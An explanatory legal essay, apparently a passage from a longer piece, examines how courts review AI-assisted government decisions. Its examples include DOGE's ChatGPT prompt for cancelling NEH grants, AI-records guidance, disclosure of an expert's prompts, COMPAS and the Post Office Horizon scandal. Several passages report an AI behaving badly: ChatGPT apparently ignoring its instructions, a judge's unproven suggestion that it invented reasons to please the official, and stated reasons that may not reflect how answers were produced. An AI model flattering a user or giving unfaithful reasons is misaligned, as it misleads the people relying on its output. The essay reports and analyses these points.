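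Lawyers disagree about how much of this material an agency must hand over. McMahon defined the record broadly, as everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that documents recording an agency's internal deliberations are generally not part of the record, and the Supreme Court has discouraged judges from probing officials' thinking since the 1940s. An agency could argue that a prompt is also part of its deliberations, like a question to an assistant.

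That argument works for an official who asks a chatbot to suggest objections to a draft, but it works badly for Fox's prompt, which he used as a rule to sort more than a thousand grants. Nobody would treat an agency's printed checklist for sorting benefit claims as an official's private thoughts.

The grants case does not settle this disagreement. McMahon decided it on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority, and did not rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. Someone who sues under that Act alone will often be limited to the agency's own record and unable to question the people who made the decision.

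Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some messages were permanently lost. The scholarly associations asked the judge to penalise the government for the loss. She refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone let them disappear to keep them out of court. The rule is harder on a person with a weaker case, who has to show that the loss damaged it and may have little other evidence of what the messages contained.

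### Which prompts US agencies have to keep

Plaintiffs can obtain only records that someone kept. The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to preserve records of their decisions, and the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how that duty applies to AI. Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent it out on August 21, 2026, with a covering notice of the same title.

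Under the guidance, using an AI tool does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what officials do with it afterwards, such as relying on it for a decision, passing it to colleagues or storing it in the agency's own systems.

| Probably a federal record | Probably not |
|---|---|
| Prompts saved in an agency system and shared, or used for official purposes beyond personal convenience | Queries and results an employee keeps only to jog her memory |
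| Outputs saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results the agency never acts on |
| An audit trail the agency captures for an investigation | An audit trail that stays in the AI system unused |
| Code written by or for the agency | Commercial software such as ChatGPT |

Fox's spreadsheet should count as a record under these tests, because he saved the answers, passed them on and used them to choose grants. The conversations stored on OpenAI's servers might not count, because under the guidance an agency has not necessarily "received" information that an outside platform merely retains. Some products also let employees turn query logging on or off, so whether any evidence exists can depend on one person's settings.

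The rules on destruction are more worrying. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. Read literally, this rule could have let officials delete Fox's sheet of prompts once they had a final list. The list would still have shown a yes or no and a short reason for each grant, but not that Fox had asked whether each grant related "at all" to DEI, or that ChatGPT had received only a brief description.

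Under the guidance, agencies' policies on AI records must protect the rights of people affected by government action. An agency that expects a lawsuit also has a separate duty to preserve evidence, which the guidance does not address. But a grant holder may need months to find a lawyer, and in the meantime an agency that expects no lawsuit could delete the prompts in good faith. It would be safer to put any prompt that helps decide someone's case in the case file and keep it as long as the rest of the file.

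### When the prompts may not exist

In one example from the guidance, an agency might decide that staff who use AI to look for documents must keep their prompts, in case it later has to prove in court how it searched. A dispute about such prompts reached a federal court in Connecticut in 2026.

In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, which most commentary calls *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, an environmental group is suing Shell companies over an ageing petroleum storage terminal. The group's expert witness is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science. According to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026), the parties disputed an AI workflow used to search or narrow down Shell's documents for her report, and Shell asked for the prompts, outputs and related material.

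On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the group to disclose the prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) explains that he treated the search as part of the expert's method, which the other side may examine under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The order appears to be the first federal decision requiring an expert to disclose AI prompts, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026).

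His reasoning is persuasive, because a search determines what the expert reads. Suppose a prompt was limited to documents in which Shell staff worried about flooding. The report might quote them all accurately, but a reader would still not know how many documents described precautions against floods.

The foundation objected that the prompts do not exist. It also argued that an agreement between the parties protected them, and that Shell had never made a formal request and had asked too late. On June 3 the district court suspended the order while it considered the objection. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the foundation had asked for the suspension because it could not disclose material that did not exist. ACEDS (2026) points out that the May order was only a docket entry, with no written opinion. The suspension and the lack of an opinion limit the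 order's value as a precedent, and anyone citing it would need to check how the district judge ruled on the objection.

If the prompts do not exist, Shell could win the legal argument but gain little, because a party cannot hand over records that were never saved, even if a judge orders it to. The team could describe the search from memory or run a similar one, but neither would reliably show which documents the original search left out. Saving each query with its results would have avoided the problem at almost no cost.

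### Finding the errors in the grants spreadsheet

In the grants case, the spreadsheet made many errors obvious because it put the grant descriptions beside ChatGPT's reasons. Anyone could see, for example, that old concert tapes have little to do with DEI. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked McDonald about several examples, and he agreed that some of the reasons were irrational or did not make sense.

The errors began with the information given to ChatGPT. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at each grant's description, size and unspent balance, but did not open the applications or the agency's reviews of them. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and was unsure how it interpreted the term. His question was also very broad, since a museum that hopes to be "inclusive" relates to DEI in some sense.

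The answer about plastics begins "This description highlights" and is nearly 180 characters long, although the prompt set a limit of 120 and, in the version ACLS published, banned that phrase. Either ChatGPT did not follow its instructions or Fox did not give the same ones every time. A reviewer would want to know which before giving much weight to the prompt's exact wording.

### What the judge decided without interpreting ChatGPT

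The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, writing that ChatGPT "was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason.

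Most of her rulings rested on evidence of what people did:

| Ruling | Main evidence | Part played by ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants | The statute, McDonald's "it's your decision" email, testimony about who wrote and sent the letters | Very small |
| Cancelling grants for their links with DEI violated free speech | The prompt, the spreadsheet's headings, testimony that no DEI grant could be on the "keep" list | Supporting |
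| Cancelling grants because they dated from the Biden administration also violated free speech | A spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", McDonald's testimony about wanting a "clean slate" | None |
| Sorting grants by race, religion, sex and similar traits violated equal protection | Fox's keyword list, the written reasons, Fox's testimony | Large |

The equal protection ruling comes closest to depending on how the model worked. McMahon found, from the reasons ChatGPT wrote, that it had classed hundreds of grants as DEI "solely because" they involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. But the experiments with planted hints showed that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Someone could have tested the finding by removing the word "Black" from a description and running the prompt again many times.

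She did not need that test, because Fox had adopted the reasons himself. When asked why the documentary on the Colfax Massacre counted as DEI, he testified, "It's focused on a singular race." A reason that an official adopts and acts on becomes the government's reason, whether or not it caused the model's output. His keyword list was also direct evidence of sorting by protected traits, and it did not involve a model.

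McMahon compared two grants for projects about veterans. ChatGPT answered yes for one on Chinese American veterans and no for the West Texas reading groups, and she concluded that race made the difference. Her conclusion is reasonable but not conclusively shown, because a controlled test would have changed only the veterans' ancestry, and these two descriptions differed in other ways too.

In one passage she speculated that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. The record does not establish this, and none of her rulings depends on it. The words "at all" could by themselves explain many of the yes answers, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no.

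### Whether the error mattered

ChatGPT's answers may have made no difference to the outcome for many of the grants. DOGE's cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and 1,057 of the cancelled grants were marked as DEI. DOGE therefore cancelled roughly 420 grants without that mark, while only about 40 grants survived. On these figures, a grant not marked as DEI still had about a nine in ten chance of cancellation (420 out of 460). If ChatGPT had answered no about the concert tapes, the recorded reason would have changed, but the orchestra would probably still have lost its grant.

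According to ACLS, Fox simply marked as DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged as at risk of promoting DEI or "gender ideology", so the 1,057 figure is not a count of ChatGPT's yes answers.

Evidence that the outcome would have been the same often helps the government. It did not help here, because the other reason for cancelling a grant, its connection with the previous administration, was also unlawful, and DOGE had no power to cancel grants at all.

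A claimant with an ordinary dispute faces a harder test. In an English judicial review, for example, the court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error. Rerun tests can provide evidence on this. In the invented benefit claim, the model still recommended rejection in 48% of runs without the caseworker's note, which does little to show that rejection was highly likely anyway. A figure of 97% would give the agency a much better argument, though the court would still have to consider what the official would have done.

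Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, had no such evidence when the parole board turned him down in 2016, after the commercial risk tool COMPAS had rated him high risk. He could read his assessment, and he found that the person who filled it in had given a wrong answer about his conduct in prison. But he could not show how much the error had raised his score, because the company that made COMPAS treated the weights as a trade secret. The board released him the following year. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler made his case widely known as an example of how trade secrets can make it harder for people to challenge evidence.

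Publishing the weights would have solved Rodríguez's problem, but the company could also have solved it without revealing its formula, by rerunning the test with the one answer corrected. The new score would not have proved how the parole board would have decided, but he could at least have shown it to the board.

### Choosing a remedy

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and without effect. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify every affected grant holder of her ruling. She also barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds. NEH may still end a grant for a lawful reason specific to that grant.

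The ruling covers people who never sued, because McMahon allowed the case to proceed as a class action. The government had argued that a court would need to examine each grant to see whether "DEI" was the right label. McMahon replied that the label's accuracy made no difference, because DOGE had applied one unlawful process to everyone. The spreadsheets helped prove that the process was the same for everyone. If each official had asked a chatbot a different question and deleted the answers, the grant holders would have found it much harder to bring a single case.

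She did not order the government to pay anyone. Claims for money owed under a federal grant may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, so a grant holder who won in New York by challenging how the government made its decision may have to sue again to get the money.

An error in a single file usually needs a smaller remedy, such as a fresh decision by another official. In the benefit case where the software cut the last page of the doctor's letter, the agency should also look for other long letters that the software cut and write to those claimants, who could not have known that part of their evidence was missing.

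### When the record itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the reviewer can trust the record. In the British Post Office scandal, courts trusted records from faulty software and convicted innocent people.

From around 2000, subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, had to use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. It was conventional software, not AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself brought most of those cases.

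Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, phoned the helpline dozens of times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a High Court judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the missing money was real. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 then bankrupted him.

The law made such mistakes more likely. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could not supply that evidence, because Fujitsu kept the lists of known faults and the Post Office knew which other branches had complained.

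In December 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems. Parliament passed an act in 2024 that overturned hundreds more.

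Most of the checks described so far would not have caught this. A hash chain protects a false figure just as well as a true one, and rerunning a calculation on false transactions gives the same false shortfall. The courts lacked information from outside the individual case: the error logs, the complaints from other branches and the history of changes Fujitsu had made. For the benefit claim, the equivalent would be the software company's list of known bugs and the agency's figures on how often claimants win appeals. A reviewer who asks only for the claimant's own file will not see either.

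### Rules on machine-generated evidence

In the United States, a party that offers a machine's output as evidence may have to show that the process produces accurate results. A human expert who reached the same conclusion would face a stricter test under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires her to base her opinion on sufficient facts and to apply reliable methods reliably. A party could therefore try to avoid Rule 702 by presenting a program's conclusion without an expert.

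In August 2025 the committee responsible for federal court rules published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would cover machine-generated evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A court could admit such evidence without an expert only if it met Rule 702's standards. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. Public comment ended on February 16, 2026. The rule could not take effect before December 2027, because new rules need approval from several bodies, including the Supreme Court, and then go to Congress for a waiting period.

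The Ministry of Justice asked in January 2025 whether criminal courts in England and Wales should stop presuming that computers work properly. Defining which machines a new rule should cover is difficult. Few people want prosecutors to have to call an expert to prove that a phone correctly recorded the time of a text message, but Horizon's account totals would also have looked routine to most judges in 2007.

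Rule 707 would have made little difference to the grants case. The plaintiffs used ChatGPT's answers to prove what Fox had in front of him when he cancelled the grants, not that concert tapes relate to DEI, so the answers did not have to be reliable. The rule would matter much more if the benefit agency relied on its model's recommendation as evidence that the claimant had no good reason for missing her appointment. The agency would then be asking the court to accept the model's conclusion, and would need to show how often the model is right about such questions.
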